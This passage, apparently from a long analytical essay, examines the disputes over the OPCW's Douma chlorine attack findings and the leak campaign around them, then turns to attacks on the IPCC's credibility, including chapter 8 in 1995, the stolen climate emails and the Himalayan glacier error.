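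The final report called an explosion unlikely because the inspectors had not found the fragmentation that one would cause. It attributed some of the scorching to a fire that, according to a witness, people had lit in the room after the attack to clear the chemical. It also recorded a similar hole in a neighbouring roof but did not explain it. Henderson and the mission therefore disagreed about whether the walls showed fragment damage, a question independent specialists could have judged from good photographs.

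The chemical results do not settle this. Concrete from the edge of the hole contained traces of the explosive TNT, as Henderson's theory would predict, but so did concrete from the street and wood from the basement, as one would expect in a town under bombardment.

Henderson's second argument was that he could find no plausible way for the bedroom cylinder to have passed through the roof with its valve intact and its fins bent as they were. Syria similarly argued that such an impact would have destroyed the bed and broken the glass objects beside it. In reply to Syria, the OPCW said that three independent analyses supported its account and that it had recorded damage to the bed and the cylinder, but it did not explain how the glass had survived.

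How much damage the cylinder should have suffered depends heavily on its speed and the angle at which it landed. A cylinder that fell from a great height, or hit the concrete valve first, should have been damaged more than one that landed flat at a lower speed. The OPCW's Investigation and Identification Team (IIT) examined this much more thoroughly when it reinvestigated the attack. According to its third report (OPCW, 2023), the team consulted specialists in terminal velocity and missile trajectories who had not worked on Douma before. The investigation included simulations of almost 80,000 trajectories and test drops by two outside institutions.

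The IIT also considered whether someone had put the cylinders beside holes from earlier shelling, made new holes, pushed the cylinders off neighbouring buildings or launched them from the ground. It rejected all these explanations and concluded that a helicopter had dropped both cylinders. The OPCW therefore tested Henderson's theory in substance. Its later investigation used more experts and more kinds of evidence than he did, and its conclusion deserves more weight than his.

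Even so, Henderson can fairly say that the OPCW never published a direct reply to his assessment. The IIT wrote more generally of "purported reports and assessments" about Douma, and thought some of them were attempts to spread disinformation. Robinson, in *The Continuing Deception Over the Douma Alleged Chemical Weapons Attack*, argues that the IIT's report contains the anomalies the dissenting inspectors had identified and leaves them unresolved. The OPCW could have made the dispute easier to judge by releasing the engineering studies and explaining, point by point, why its experts disagreed with Henderson.

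### The dispute over chlorine levels

The second inspector, a chemist named Brendan Whelan, helped write the first draft of the mission's interim report in June 2018. His objections were about what the evidence could support, and unlike Henderson, he offered no theory of how the cylinders had arrived.

Whelan discovered that managers had prepared a different version of the draft. In an email of 22 June 2018, which later leaked, he complained that this version exaggerated the evidence for chlorine. The first draft, in a copy posted by Bellingcat (2020), based its conclusion on the "levels" of chlorinated compounds in the samples. The altered version, also posted by Bellingcat (2020), called them "high levels". Whelan objected to "high", saying that most of the compounds were present at only a few parts per billion.

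Whelan won this argument, at least for a time. In its interim report of 6 July, the OPCW (2018) said only that the laboratories had found "various chlorinated organic chemicals" and that the team was still working out what this meant. In the final report of 2019, it restored the word "levels" but not "high". Dropping "high" counts in favour of the OPCW's internal process, although Whelan had to protest to get the change.

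The final report gave figures for chloride and several metals, but still gave no concentrations for the most important compounds. Low concentrations would not rule out chlorine gas, because the amount left in wood after two weeks depends on the material, the moisture and the length of exposure. But readers need to know whether the levels were higher than in similar wood that had not been exposed to gas. The mission did not show this, so its published report left Whelan's most important chemical objection unanswered.

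Some critics have also attacked the claim that the compounds do not occur naturally. Almost the same words appear in the first draft, so managers did not impose the claim. It is a weakness in the mission's reasoning, but not evidence of political interference.

To re-examine the chemical evidence, the IIT asked the laboratories to search their original data for particular compounds, commissioned new analyses from a third laboratory and consulted an independent chemist. It considered data on 70 samples in total. It also examined whether somebody could have contaminated the sites with bleach or pesticides, and found nothing concrete to support that. Syria never let the IIT visit the sites, so its new chemical evidence came from existing material. Re-examining that material could correct laboratory errors, but could not make up for the control samples that nobody took in 2018.

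### Whether the symptoms fit chlorine

Whelan's objection about symptoms was stronger. People exposed to chlorine usually try to get away, because it smells and burns the eyes and throat. In the videos, however, many victims seemed to have collapsed where they were. Some had foam covering their faces, while others lying close by had none.

The first draft of the interim report said that the symptoms did not fit chlorine or similar gases. It gave two possible explanations: a more toxic, undetected chemical had killed the victims, or they had died in some other way. OPCW staff had also consulted toxicologists in Germany in June 2018. According to leaked minutes, the toxicologists saw no match between the symptoms and chlorine exposure.

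The final report left out both the first draft's statement and this consultation. Its timeline lists meetings with toxicologists in September and October 2018 but none in June. The OPCW may have had good reasons to prefer the later advice, perhaps because those experts had more information, but investigators who get conflicting expert opinions on a central question should report the conflict. The omission is the best evidence for Whelan's charge that the final report hid disagreement.

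The report did say that the victims had collapsed very quickly, that the foam was thicker than ordinary airway secretions, and that a wide range of chemicals could explain what the videos showed. A careful reader would see from this that the symptoms did not point clearly to chlorine, but the report did not mention that specialists had reportedly ruled chlorine out.

The IIT answered that the gas had been far more concentrated than in a typical chlorine leak. It concluded that the roof cylinder had ruptured on impact and quickly released chlorine through the hole into the building. The team used two independently developed models of how the gas spread and consulted another toxicologist, who was new to the case.

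A rough calculation shows that one cylinder could have held enough gas to kill. A full cylinder of this size would contain about 150 kilograms of liquid chlorine, which would expand to some 50 cubic metres of gas. If the gas spread evenly through a building of 5,000 cubic metres, it would make up 1 per cent of the air, or 10,000 parts per million. Chlorine can kill within minutes at about 1,000 parts per million. Much of the gas would have escaped through broken windows, but the concentration near the cylinder would have been well above the average. The calculation assumes a full cylinder and a rapid release, so it shows only that the IIT's explanation is physically possible.

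The Director-General also explained to the Security Council why people had not reached safety. According to UN News' *‘Reasonable grounds’ to believe Syrian Government was behind deadly chlorine gas attack*, he said that some residents recognised the gas, knew it was heavier than air and went upstairs. Going upstairs normally makes sense, but in this building it took them towards the cylinder. Those who stayed in the basement were also in danger, because the gas sank.

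This accounts for the deaths on several floors and helps explain the rapid collapse, but it explains less well why people lying near one another had such different amounts of foam. Critics also point to signs that someone moved bodies during the night. The mission itself noted that many victims in one video seemed to have been gathered in a single room. Rescuers often collect bodies, so this is weak evidence of staging, but it makes the victims' positions a less reliable guide to how they died.

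### The attribution to the Syrian air force

Dissenting inspectors and their supporters wanted the whole mission to discuss its findings with member states. The *Briefing note on the final report of the OPCW fact-finding mission*, by critics of the report, says that on 14 March 2019 the Executive Council voted down a proposal for a briefing by all the team members. Governments may have wanted to protect inspectors from political pressure, but they lost a chance to hear the technical disagreement before it leaked.

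The IIT began its own Douma investigation in January 2021 and reported on 27 January 2023. It found reasonable grounds to believe that at least one Syrian Mi-8/17 helicopter had taken off from Dumayr airbase and dropped the two cylinders between 19:10 and 19:40. It said gas from the roof cylinder killed 43 people, all of whom it could name. The bedroom cylinder only partly ruptured, and its gas mildly affected people who went to look at it.

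This went well beyond the 2019 report, which had not said who was responsible or what had killed the victims. The IIT drew on 66 witness statements, satellite images, authenticated videos and more than 19,000 files. It also traced the modification and filling of the cylinders to the base at Dumayr, according to Arab News' *Watchdog blames Syria’s air force for deadly chlorine attack*. The team reported that Russian forces shared the base and that only Syria and Russia controlled the airspace over Douma that evening. It identified four alleged perpetrators but did not publish their names, according to Lincoln Daily News' *Chemical weapons watchdog blames Syrian air force for Douma attack*.

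The evidence about the helicopter is important because it does not depend on wood samples or the shape of a hole. A UN commission of inquiry also concluded in 2018 that a helicopter had dropped chlorine on the apartment block at about 19:30. But Al-Bab's *Syria conflict unanswered questions about Douma chemical attack* (2018) points out that the commission mentioned only one cylinder and was unsure whether chlorine had caused all the deaths. The commission's agreement with the IIT on the helicopter therefore counts for more than its other findings on the case.

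A few witnesses placed the first gas casualties at the hospital shortly after 19:00, slightly before the earliest time the IIT gave for the drop. People under bombardment often misjudge the time, so a difference of minutes only slightly weakens the finding. Readers also cannot check some of the flight evidence, because the IIT protected its sources.

The IIT belonged to the same organisation as the mission and used the same "reasonable grounds" standard. A body outside the OPCW would have been more convincing to people who already distrusted the organisation. But the IIT used ten outside experts and specialists, and asked Syria and Russia for evidence. Syria did not reply to its detailed request of December 2021. Russia answered a similar request by saying that the IIT had no legal basis, and sent no supporting evidence.

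Syria and Russia had both said that rebels and rescue workers staged the attack. To support that claim, they needed to explain how the staging team had obtained 43 bodies, moved them through a town under heavy shelling and left chlorine traces in two buildings. The rebels might have had access to a cylinder, because inspectors found a yellow one in a warehouse that rebels had used. The inspectors could not safely test its contents, and it lacked the modifications seen on the other two cylinders. Neither government ever produced a detailed account that fitted all of this evidence.

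The IIT's conclusion best explains the evidence as a whole. Henderson and Whelan raised reasonable questions about parts of the case, and Whelan corrected at least one exaggeration. Neither showed that staging explained the evidence better, although Whelan's criticisms did not require him to.

### Testimony since the fall of Assad

After the Assad government fell in December 2024, people in Douma could speak about the attack with less fear of its security services. That month the BBC published an interview with Abdul Rahman Hijazi, who had given evidence to the OPCW's investigators. He said intelligence officers had detained him and told him to blame the deaths on dust. In January 2025 AFP published similar accounts from medical workers, who said officials had pressed them to deny a chemical attack.

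These accounts help explain why the mission heard two such different stories in 2018. They also support the IIT's 2023 report that medical staff and rescuers faced threats. They make the denials collected in Damascus much less reliable, and those denials were an important part of the case against an attack.

Former rebels now lead the government, so witnesses may have new reasons to blame Assad. Their accounts are still more credible because they agree with what the IIT had heard from other sources while Assad was in power. They do not resolve Henderson's engineering questions or show how much trichlorophenol was in the wood. Flight records from Dumayr, if they survive, or an examination of the graves would be better evidence on who carried out the attack and how the victims died.

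## The campaign against the Douma report

Henderson and Whelan made fairly limited claims. Henderson thought it more probable that someone had placed the two cylinders by hand, and Whelan thought the OPCW had overstated its evidence for chlorine. Activists and governments presented these claims as proof that rebels had staged the attack and that Western powers controlled the OPCW. The OPCW responded late and published little, which left others to explain the dispute.

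### Russian operations before the leak

Russian intelligence targeted the OPCW before the inspectors had begun to disagree. On 13 April 2018, the day before the Fact-Finding Mission reached Damascus, Dutch military intelligence caught four officers of the GRU, Russia's military intelligence service, in a hotel car park beside the OPCW's headquarters in The Hague. Their hired car held equipment for breaking into wifi networks. The Netherlands expelled them and published its evidence that October, including a taxi receipt for a journey from a GRU building to a Moscow airport. Russia said the men had been on a routine trip. The OPCW's Director-General, Fernando Arias, said it was not the first attempt against the organisation, according to al-bab's *Deniers of chemical attacks in Syria* (2026). Al-bab is the website of Brian Whitaker, a journalist who is himself involved in the argument, having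 written a book disputing the staging claims.

The officers may have wanted material on Douma or on Sergei Skripal, a former Russian intelligence officer who had been poisoned in England that March. They cannot have taken Henderson's assessment, because he finished it ten months later. The operation is therefore good evidence that Russia wanted confidential OPCW material, but not that Russia was behind the later leaks.

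The next day, Russia's foreign minister, Sergei Lavrov, quoted a confidential laboratory report from the Skripal case. It recorded traces of BZ, an incapacitating chemical, and he suggested that BZ had poisoned Skripal and his daughter, not the Russian-developed nerve agent Novichok. The laboratory had detected BZ, but the OPCW explained a few days later that it came from a control sample, which the organisation had sent to check that the laboratory was working properly. The report seemed to support Lavrov's false conclusion because his audience did not have the rest of the file.

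Whitaker also suspects that Russia saw Henderson's assessment before the public did. On 26 April 2019, more than two weeks before the leak, Russia sent the OPCW a letter that made very similar points about the cylinders. The letter is weak evidence, because Russian forces had controlled the area and Russian specialists could have made the same arguments independently.

### From the leak to the Security Council

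On 13 May 2019 the Working Group on Syria, Propaganda and Media, a group of mainly British academics, published Henderson's assessment. Henderson had written only about probabilities, but the group said it was "beyond reasonable doubt" that the attack was staged. According to al-bab's *Leaked OPCW document*, the group also claimed that France, Britain and the United States had "hijacked" the OPCW at the top.

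The OPCW's press office first said that Henderson had never belonged to the Fact-Finding Mission. The organisation later described him as a liaison officer in Damascus who had temporarily helped the mission. Two days after the leak, the OPCW suspended him and had him escorted out of the building.

It said the mission had left out his assessment because the idea that the cylinders had been placed by hand pointed towards a culprit, and the mission had no mandate to assign blame. Henderson had instead passed the document to the IIT, which had that mandate. This was a poor reason for not addressing the assessment, because the mission's own report explained how the cylinders could have fallen onto the buildings, and that pointed to the Syrian government just as clearly. The mandate should have allowed both explanations or neither. Henderson had submitted his final draft only two days before publication,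 which is a better reason for leaving it out, but the mission could still have published a short reply afterwards.

In October 2019 Whelan, under the name "Alex", presented his case to an invited panel in Brussels. The Courage Foundation, which supports whistleblowers and has close links to WikiLeaks, hosted the panel. The panel said it was unanimously convinced and asked that all the Douma inspectors be free to report their views to the OPCW's member states. José Bustani, whom the United States had pushed out as Director-General in 2002, took part. In the Courage Foundation's *Analytical Points* (2019), he wrote that the evidence of irregular behaviour "confirms doubts and suspicions I already had".

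Bustani was a valuable ally because he knew the organisation and had won his own complaint against it at a tribunal. But he had left seventeen years earlier and had no inside knowledge of the Douma investigation. The panel also heard only one side, and outsiders could not check its judgement because Whelan's documents were still private. The linguist Noam Chomsky, the film director Oliver Stone and George Carey, a former Archbishop of Canterbury, signed an open letter supporting the panel's appeal.

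WikiLeaks published Whelan's email of complaint on 23 November 2019, just before the OPCW's annual conference. It published five more documents on 14 December and others over the following weeks.

On 20 January 2020 Russia called an Arria-formula meeting in New York, an informal gathering at which Security Council members can hear outside speakers. According to a summary circulated by the United Nations (2020), Henderson, an engineer, told the meeting that by July 2018 the team had serious misgivings about whether a chemical attack had occurred. He also said that he was not a whistleblower, that he held the OPCW in the highest regard, and that science and engineering should settle the matter. The next speaker, the head of a Russian foundation, presented testimony from 15 witnesses, and Russia's OPCW representative said that someone had staged the scene as a provocation. Russia thus presented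 Henderson's request for a technical review alongside its own claim that the review was unnecessary.

The United States objected that Russia was using the Council to weaken the OPCW's credibility. The researcher Jean Pascal Zanders, quoted in *Russia Disputes OPCW Findings* (Masterson, 2020), said Russia chose New York because diplomats at the UN were less familiar with the evidence and easier to influence. He said the campaign had made little progress at the OPCW because its staff and most delegates knew the subject well.

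Russia invited Bustani to address a formal Council meeting on 5 October 2020. Six members, including the United States, Britain and France, voted against letting him speak, so Russia's ambassador read his statement to the Council instead. The six had some reason to object to a witness with no direct knowledge of the case, but blocking him let the campaign say that Western governments were afraid of his testimony.

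### What the leaked drafts showed

The WikiLeaks documents contradicted part of the earlier press reports, which had quoted "Alex" as saying that the first draft of the interim report described Douma as "a non chemical-related event". In the draft itself, the team listed such an event as one possibility and said it did not have enough evidence to decide.

Other critics said that managers had gutted the draft, which had shrunk from 116 pages to 34 and then to 26 in the published version. In al-bab's *Leaked OPCW documents*, Whitaker found that much of the difference came from the annexes. Without them, the cut was still large, from 30 pages to 16 and then to 11, but most of the missing material reappeared in the final report, either intact or revised after further work. The final report also adopted the three wording corrections Whelan had requested in his June 2018 email.

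One deletion does not fit the theory that managers removed only what was inconvenient to them. The first draft explained how gas from the roof cylinder could have spread down the stairwell. This explanation supported the case for a chlorine attack, but neither published report included it.

The documents did confirm a real argument. On 5 July 2018, the day before the interim report came out, the team leader, Sami Barrek, removed a sentence about the concentrations of chlorinated compounds. A colleague warned that readers might take the mere presence of these compounds as proof of an attack. Another asked whether he was overruling the team. Barrek replied that most of its members supported him and that he could decide alone if necessary. A third colleague, trying to find a compromise, called the problem "political wordsmithing" and noted pressure from all sides.

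Barrek's decision was a mistake, because the concentrations were the main thing a chemist would want to know. The emails barely support the charge that he acted for a foreign government. Henderson did tell the New York meeting that three American officials had briefed the team that same day, 5 July, and claimed to have proof of the attack. When Syria asked about this, the OPCW neither confirmed nor denied it, but said its Executive Council had asked all states to share relevant information. If the Americans hoped to change the interim report, they had little success, since it did not conclude that a chemical attack had taken place.

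### The confidentiality inquiry

Arias opened an inquiry into the leak in July 2019, led by his deputy, Odette Melono, with help from two external investigators. They interviewed 29 people and examined emails and other electronic records. Henderson declined to take part, and Whelan set conditions that the OPCW would not accept. The OPCW published the findings on 6 February 2020 in its *Report of the Investigation into Possible Breaches of Confidentiality* (2020), which called the two men Inspector A and Inspector B. Melono (2020) introduced the results to member states.

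| | Henderson (Inspector A) | Whelan (Inspector B) |
|---|---|---|
| Status in the mission | Not a member, minor supporting role | Member |
| Work in Syria | Visited some sites, took measurements, helped process the cylinders | Stayed at the Damascus command post because he lacked field training |
| Left the OPCW | May 2019 | August 2018 |
| Main breach found | Gave secret files to two university professors | Discussed secret information with staff who had no need to know it |
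| Found to have leaked the assessment | No, insufficient evidence | No, insufficient evidence |

According to the inquiry, Henderson contacted engineering companies without permission in July 2018, and the team leader told him to stop. He then recruited the professors, told them that the OPCW had officially engaged them, and corresponded with them through his private email account. He gave them a USB drive that he said contained only public material, but the investigators found files on it from the OPCW's most secret category, "Highly Protected". A senior official approved the work in writing, but according to the inquiry that official did not know the team leader had told Henderson to stop.

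In a March 2019 memo to Arias, Henderson said managers had given him the task of analysing the cylinders and then gradually excluded him. He said the head of the inspectorate had approved his use of outside engineers in writing. He also said that about 20 inspectors were worried about the final report, and that only one of its authors belonged to the group that had worked in Douma. The inquiry's account also includes the written approval, and the inquiry accepted that the OPCW had asked him to list the information on the cylinders and decide what further studies needed.

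The dispute over whether Henderson was a member of the mission is partly about paperwork. The inquiry said his name was missing from the mission's mandates. Syria replied that the OPCW had sent it a notice on 27 April 2018 adding him to the visiting team. The OPCW repeated that he was not a member and did not explain the notice. His status does not affect whether a cylinder could have made the hole in the terrace.

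Whelan had helped to write the interim report and, according to the inquiry, had agreed in writing to the published version. That counts against any claim that he opposed the interim report when it came out, but it does not address his complaints about the final report, which appeared six months after he left. The inquiry noted that he had not seen the evidence the mission gathered in those months. This was a reasonable point about his overall judgement, but it had no bearing on whether the OPCW had left out advice he had personally heard from the German toxicologists.

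When Arias presented the inquiry, he told governments that the two inspectors' conclusions were "erroneous, uninformed, and wrong". The inquiry could not support that statement. The OPCW told Syria four months later that the inquiry's purpose was to find out whether staff had broken confidentiality rules, and that it did not assess the content of the information. Arias had other grounds for rejecting the inspectors' views, including the three outside engineering studies. But he should have kept the technical argument separate from the disciplinary finding, because a breach of confidentiality does not show that an inspector's technical conclusions are wrong.

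### Whelan's appeal

Whelan challenged his punishment, which included a lifetime ban on working for the OPCW, at the International Labour Organization's tribunal, which had ruled for Bustani in 2003. The tribunal found that the OPCW had not properly informed him of the charges. It set aside the OPCW's 2020 and 2022 decisions against him and awarded him €20,000 in damages and €2,000 in costs, according to Almassian in *Whistleblower Vindicated*. He had originally asked for €350,000.

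The judgment received almost no attention for about six months, until Whelan published an article about it on 30 April 2026. Supporters then called him "vindicated". Whitaker and Almassian, who disagree about almost everything else, both report that the tribunal did not rule on the Douma evidence. The judgment vindicated Whelan on how the OPCW had treated him, a serious matter because the organisation had publicly condemned him after an unfair process.

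The case also brought out new documents. In one submission, the OPCW complained that his letters to Arias contained Highly Protected information from toxicologists that the final report had not included. In *‘Highly Protected’*, Mate presents this as an admission that the OPCW buried the evidence. The submission officially confirms that the information existed and that the published report left it out, but it gives no reason for the omission, and concealment is only one possibility.

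Whelan (2026) says he tried to raise the matter privately, writing to Arias in March 2019, before any leak, and again in April. Arias answered on 7 June, reminding him of his secrecy agreement but not addressing the substance. That August Whelan asked two former colleagues for help. They forwarded his message to Arias's chief of cabinet, who replied that the Director-General's instructions were "to not engage with this person". The inquiry was under way by then, and a manager might reasonably tell staff not to discuss it with a suspect, though Whelan says he learned only that day that he was one. The inquiry also cannot explain the silence in March and April.

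### Secrecy and dissent at the OPCW

The OPCW had good reasons for some of its secrecy. Witnesses risked threats from the Syrian government, and the men in the car park showed that a hostile state would try hard to get its files. Publishing the outside engineers' names could have exposed them to hacking or harassment.

These reasons do not apply to the engineers' calculations. In April 2020 Syria asked the OPCW to release the three engineering reports with names and addresses removed. The OPCW replied two months later that it had authorised the engineers' access to its files and taken precautions, but did not respond to the request itself. Syria was not neutral, but the request was sensible because the dimensions of a cylinder, the thickness of a roof and the assumed speed of impact do not identify any witness.

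Whether to publish the chemical results is a harder question. Exact concentrations would have helped outside chemists, but a government that used chlorine might also have learned from them how thoroughly it needed to clean a site. The OPCW could have shown the data to specialists nominated by several member states, including Russia, on condition that they published their conclusions and kept the details confidential. A Russian specialist might have leaked the data, so the arrangement would have worked only for material that could do little harm if the Syrian government obtained it.

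More disclosure would mainly have helped people who had not made up their minds, and it would have made each leak less dramatic. It would not have persuaded everyone, since activists repeated the claim about a "non chemical-related event" even after readers could see that the draft did not say so.

The OPCW's larger failure was having no published procedure for inspectors who disagreed with a report. Henderson showed his assessment to at least seven colleagues who were not supposed to see it, and Whelan kept writing to people who would not meet him. A panel of outside scientists with security clearance could have heard them both and published a short decision. After the inquiry, the OPCW introduced more confidentiality training and yearly staff declarations, and began reviewing its rules to tighten secrecy. The inquiry's report announced no procedure for handling future dissent by inspectors.

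### How member states voted

There is little sign that governments stopped supporting the OPCW in votes, as some should have if the campaign had damaged its standing with them. Russia opposed the budgets adopted in 2018 and 2019 because they paid for the new IIT. The first vote took place before the leaks, and the second came days after WikiLeaks published Whelan's email.

| Date | Decision by the Conference of member states | For | Against |
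|---|---|---|---|
| November 2018 | Adopt the 2019 budget | 99 | 27 |
| November 2019 | Adopt the 2020 budget | 106 | 19 |
| April 2021 | Suspend Syria's voting rights | 87 | 15 |

Opposition to the budget fell during the year of the leaks. At the same 2019 conference, Syria proposed an open debate on Douma, much as the Courage Foundation had asked. According to al-bab, only six other governments supported it: Russia, China, Iran, Venezuela, Belarus and Nicaragua. All six were already friendly with Damascus, so the campaign apparently won over no new governments.

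The April 2021 vote is less direct evidence. The Conference suspended Syria over sarin and chlorine attacks at Ltamenah in 2017 and its failure to declare its remaining weapons, so a government could doubt the Douma report and still vote for suspension. Of the 34 states that abstained, some may have doubted the OPCW's methods, but others probably wanted to avoid choosing between Russia and the West.

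In November 2023 Russia failed to win a seat on the organisation's Executive Council for the first time, losing to Ukraine, Poland and Lithuania, and it failed again in 2024. The invasion of Ukraine is a much more likely explanation than the Douma campaign, since Russia had kept its seat throughout the campaign's most active years.

On 9 July 2026 the Executive Council restored Syria's rights by consensus. Abdulghany reports in *The Restoration of Syria's Institutional Rights* that Qatar proposed the decision and 66 other states co-sponsored it. According to Euronews' *Global chemical weapons watchdog reinstates Syria's voting rights* (2026), the reason given was a "significant change in circumstances", which meant the fall of Assad and not any error in the earlier findings. The new government had let inspectors visit more than 20 suspected sites and handed over more than 50,000 pages of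 documents.

Robinson writes in *Dr Brendan Whelan's ILOAT Win Reveals Clear Evidence of OPCW Corruption* that he, Bustani and two former UN officials appealed again to the Security Council and OPCW members in February 2026.

None of these votes measures what the public believes. Governments vote according to their alliances and interests, and their delegates in The Hague have experts to advise them. Most people who heard about Douma from a film director or a television host had no such commitments or advice. The list of well-known supporters shows that the campaign reached a large audience, but not how many people it persuaded. Measuring that would require surveys that asked the same questions before and after the leaks. Public belief can also reach governments later. For example, the politicians Whelan thanks for speaking out include Tulsi Gabbard, a former member of the US Congress who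 became Director of National Intelligence in 2025.

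## Attacks on the credibility of the IPCC

Because the IPCC works from published research, its opponents have mostly tried to discredit its assessments. Industry lobbyists, think tanks and an unidentified hacker started most of these attacks, and some governments then used them. In 2025 the US government went further and commissioned a rival assessment.

### The changes to chapter 8

In its second assessment, completed in 1995, the IPCC concluded for the first time that people were probably already changing the climate. After several lines of caveats, the summary that governments approved referred to "a discernible human influence on global climate". The evidence was in chapter 8, whose lead author was Benjamin Santer, an American climate modeller.

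Earlier models that included only carbon dioxide produced about 1 °C of warming over the previous century, twice the measured amount, and put too much of it in the northern hemisphere. Santer and other researchers added sulphate particles from burning coal and oil, which cool the air mostly over northern industrial regions. The models then matched the observed pattern much better, and the match improved over time, as it should if human emissions were the cause.

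Governments accepted the chapter in Madrid in November 1995. Reviewers and delegates had asked for changes, and Santer made them in early December, before the full Panel accepted the whole report in Rome. John Houghton, who co-chaired the working group, had authorised the changes. Santer cut some sentences that stressed scientists' doubts, and a concluding summary because no other chapter had one. Nobody reviewed the chapter again. The Global Climate Coalition (1996), a lobby group of American businesses, accused the IPCC of rewriting the chapter without authority. On 12 June 1996 Frederick Seitz, a physicist and former president of the US National Academy of Sciences, repeated the charge in the *Wall Street Journal*. He had not attended the meetings or asked Santer whether anyone had authorised the changes.

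In *The 1995 IPCC Report*, Edwards and Schneider (1997) found that the rules required authors to respond to comments but did not specify when a chapter became final, so the rules neither allowed nor prohibited changes after acceptance. Schneider was not neutral, because he had helped discuss the chapter in Madrid and had signed Santer's reply to Seitz. But he and Edwards conceded that the critics' reading of the rules was not completely implausible. They also noted that no member government had ever backed the complaint, not even Saudi Arabia, which had led the opposition to the chapter in Madrid.

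*Hot Politics*, from the Competitive Enterprise Institute, an American free-market group, raises a more serious objection. The US State Department had asked for authors to modify their chapters after the Madrid meeting, and IPCC officials said the changes brought chapter 8 into line with the summary. The summary is supposed to follow the chapters, so this looks like governments editing the science. However, about six dozen climate scientists had debated the chapter for hours in July 1995, months before that meeting, and its basic conclusions had largely survived. Governments therefore did not supply the chapter's conclusion, though the journal *Nature* said the late changes might have caused "a subtle shift" towards it, which seems fair.

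Schneider's recollections of Madrid also show how a lobby group can work through a government. Saudi delegates often objected soon after receiving notes from the Global Climate Coalition's representative. When the chair set up a group to redraft the disputed text with the authors, Saudi Arabia sent nobody. Kenya's only delegate, who had wanted the whole chapter dropped, attended, listened for about half the session, and then told the full meeting that he had no more objections.

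Despite the attack, the United States changed its policy in July 1996, announcing that it would support a binding target for emissions and quoting the IPCC report at length. Santer spent most of that summer answering accusations instead of doing research. In 1999 the IPCC closed the gap in its rules. Authors could still change an accepted chapter to make it consistent with the summary, but they had to list the changes in writing for governments to see.

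### The stolen emails

In November 2009, less than three weeks before the Copenhagen climate summit, someone published more than 1,000 emails from the University of East Anglia in England. The university's Climatic Research Unit maintained one of the main records of global temperature, and several of its researchers had written for the IPCC. The police later concluded that an outsider had broken into the server over the internet, but never identified the hacker. There is no good evidence that a government was responsible. Before the summit, Saudi Arabia's chief negotiator told the BBC that the emails showed there was no relationship between human activity and climate change.

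The most quoted of the emails stolen in 2009 from the University of East Anglia's Climatic Research Unit was written in 1999 by the unit's director, Phil Jones, who said he had used a colleague's "trick" to "hide the decline". He was referring to a decline in tree-ring values, though many readers thought he meant a decline in temperature. Researchers use tree rings to estimate temperatures from before thermometers existed. In some northern forests, the rings had followed temperature until about 1960, then suggested cooling while thermometers showed warming. For a graph on the cover of a World Meteorological Organization publication, Jones replaced the recent tree-ring values with thermometer readings and did not show where one record ended and the other began.

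The graph hid evidence that trees had failed to register recent warmth. This mattered because trees might also have missed warm periods centuries ago, which would make the present look more unusual than it is. But researchers had already described the problem in journals, and the IPCC discussed it in its 2007 assessment. The thermometer record of modern warming did not depend on tree rings.

Another email seemed to show an attempt to censor the IPCC. In 2004 Jones wrote that he and a fellow author would keep two papers out of the next assessment, even if they had to "redefine what the peer-review literature is". The finished chapter cited both. Either Jones was venting to a friend or the other authors and reviewers limited what he could do. The email is still good evidence that an IPCC author was prepared to judge papers unfairly.

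In the most damaging message, sent in May 2008, Jones asked colleagues to delete their emails about the IPCC. A critic had already requested such correspondence under freedom of information law.

Three British inquiries reported in 2010. A parliamentary committee found no reason to question Jones's scientific honesty but criticised the unit for withholding data and methods. A panel of scientists under Lord Oxburgh, a geologist, read eleven of the unit's papers and found no deliberate malpractice, though it was surprised that researchers who relied so heavily on statistics had not worked more closely with statisticians. The longest inquiry, under Sir Muir Russell, a former head of the Scottish civil service, cleared the researchers of dishonesty. It also found a consistent failure to be open and called the 1999 graph misleading.

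The university had set up both the Oxburgh and the Russell inquiries, so critics called them a whitewash. The objection has some force, because Russell later told members of Parliament that he had not directly asked Jones whether he had deleted emails. But one of his team's results does not depend on anyone's good faith. In about two days, the team downloaded temperature data from public sources, wrote its own program and obtained a trend much like the unit's. Critics with the same skills could have done this at any time.

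Britain's Information Commissioner's Office separately found that the university had mishandled requests for information, although it was too late to prosecute anyone. The researchers had treated many of the requests as harassment, and some probably were, but refusing them made it look as if the researchers were hiding what was only ordinary data.

### A wrong date for the Himalayan glaciers

The emails contained no error that affected an IPCC finding, but the IPCC's 2007 report on the impacts of climate change contained a serious error. Its chapter on Asia described the likelihood of Himalayan glaciers disappearing by 2035 "and perhaps sooner" as very high. The next sentence stated that the glaciers would probably shrink from 500,000 to 100,000 square kilometres by the same year. The two sentences contradict each other, and the Himalayas have only about 33,000 square kilometres of glaciers.

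Cogley (2010), in *Tracking the Source of Glacier Misinformation*, calculated that the Himalayan glaciers would have to melt 25 times faster than they had between 1960 and 1999 to disappear by 2035. He traced the claim through a report by the environmental group WWF, which the IPCC had cited. Banerjee and Collins (2010), in *Anatomy of IPCC's Mistake on Himalayan Glaciers and Year 2035*, then found almost the same sentences in an Indian environmental magazine.

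| Source | Claim |
|---|---|
| Vladimir Kotlyakov, a Russian glaciologist, 1996 | The world's glaciers outside the polar regions will shrink from 500,000 to 100,000 square kilometres by 2350 |
| *Down to Earth*, an Indian magazine, April 1999 | The same areas, but by 2035, in an article on the Himalayas, which also predicts that Himalayan glaciers will disappear by then |
| *New Scientist*, 1999 | Himalayan glaciers could disappear by 2035, according to the Indian glaciologist Syed Hasnain |
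| WWF, 2005 | The 2035 date, citing *New Scientist* |
| IPCC, 2007 | Both *Down to Earth* claims, nearly word for word, citing WWF |

An arithmetic mistake supports the view that the IPCC authors copied the magazine *Down to Earth*. One glacier had retreated 2,840 metres in 121 years, or about 23 metres a year. The magazine and the IPCC both gave a figure of about 135 metres a year, the result of dividing by 21 instead of 121. WWF gave the correct figure. Banerjee and Collins suspect that an author pasted in the magazine's text, and that a colleague later added the WWF reference because a reviewer had asked for more sources. They call this speculation, but it would explain why the IPCC cited a WWF report that did not contain the figure of 500,000 square kilometres.

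The swapped digits in 2350 explain the false date for the glaciers' shrinking area, but may not explain the prediction that the glaciers would disappear. *Down to Earth* attributed that prediction to an unpublished study by Hasnain, but the study contains no such date, and Hasnain has disowned the prediction.

Several reviewers had seen problems before publication. David Saltz, an Israeli ecologist, pointed out the contradiction: "100,000? You just said it will disappear." Hayley Fowler, of Newcastle University, sent references suggesting that some glaciers in the western Himalayas were growing. Japan's government questioned how likely the predicted melting was. The authors told Fowler they could not get the papers, although colleagues elsewhere in the IPCC used at least one. They told Saltz they had "missed to clarify this one" and left the contradiction in place. In reply to Japan, they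 added "likely" to one sentence.

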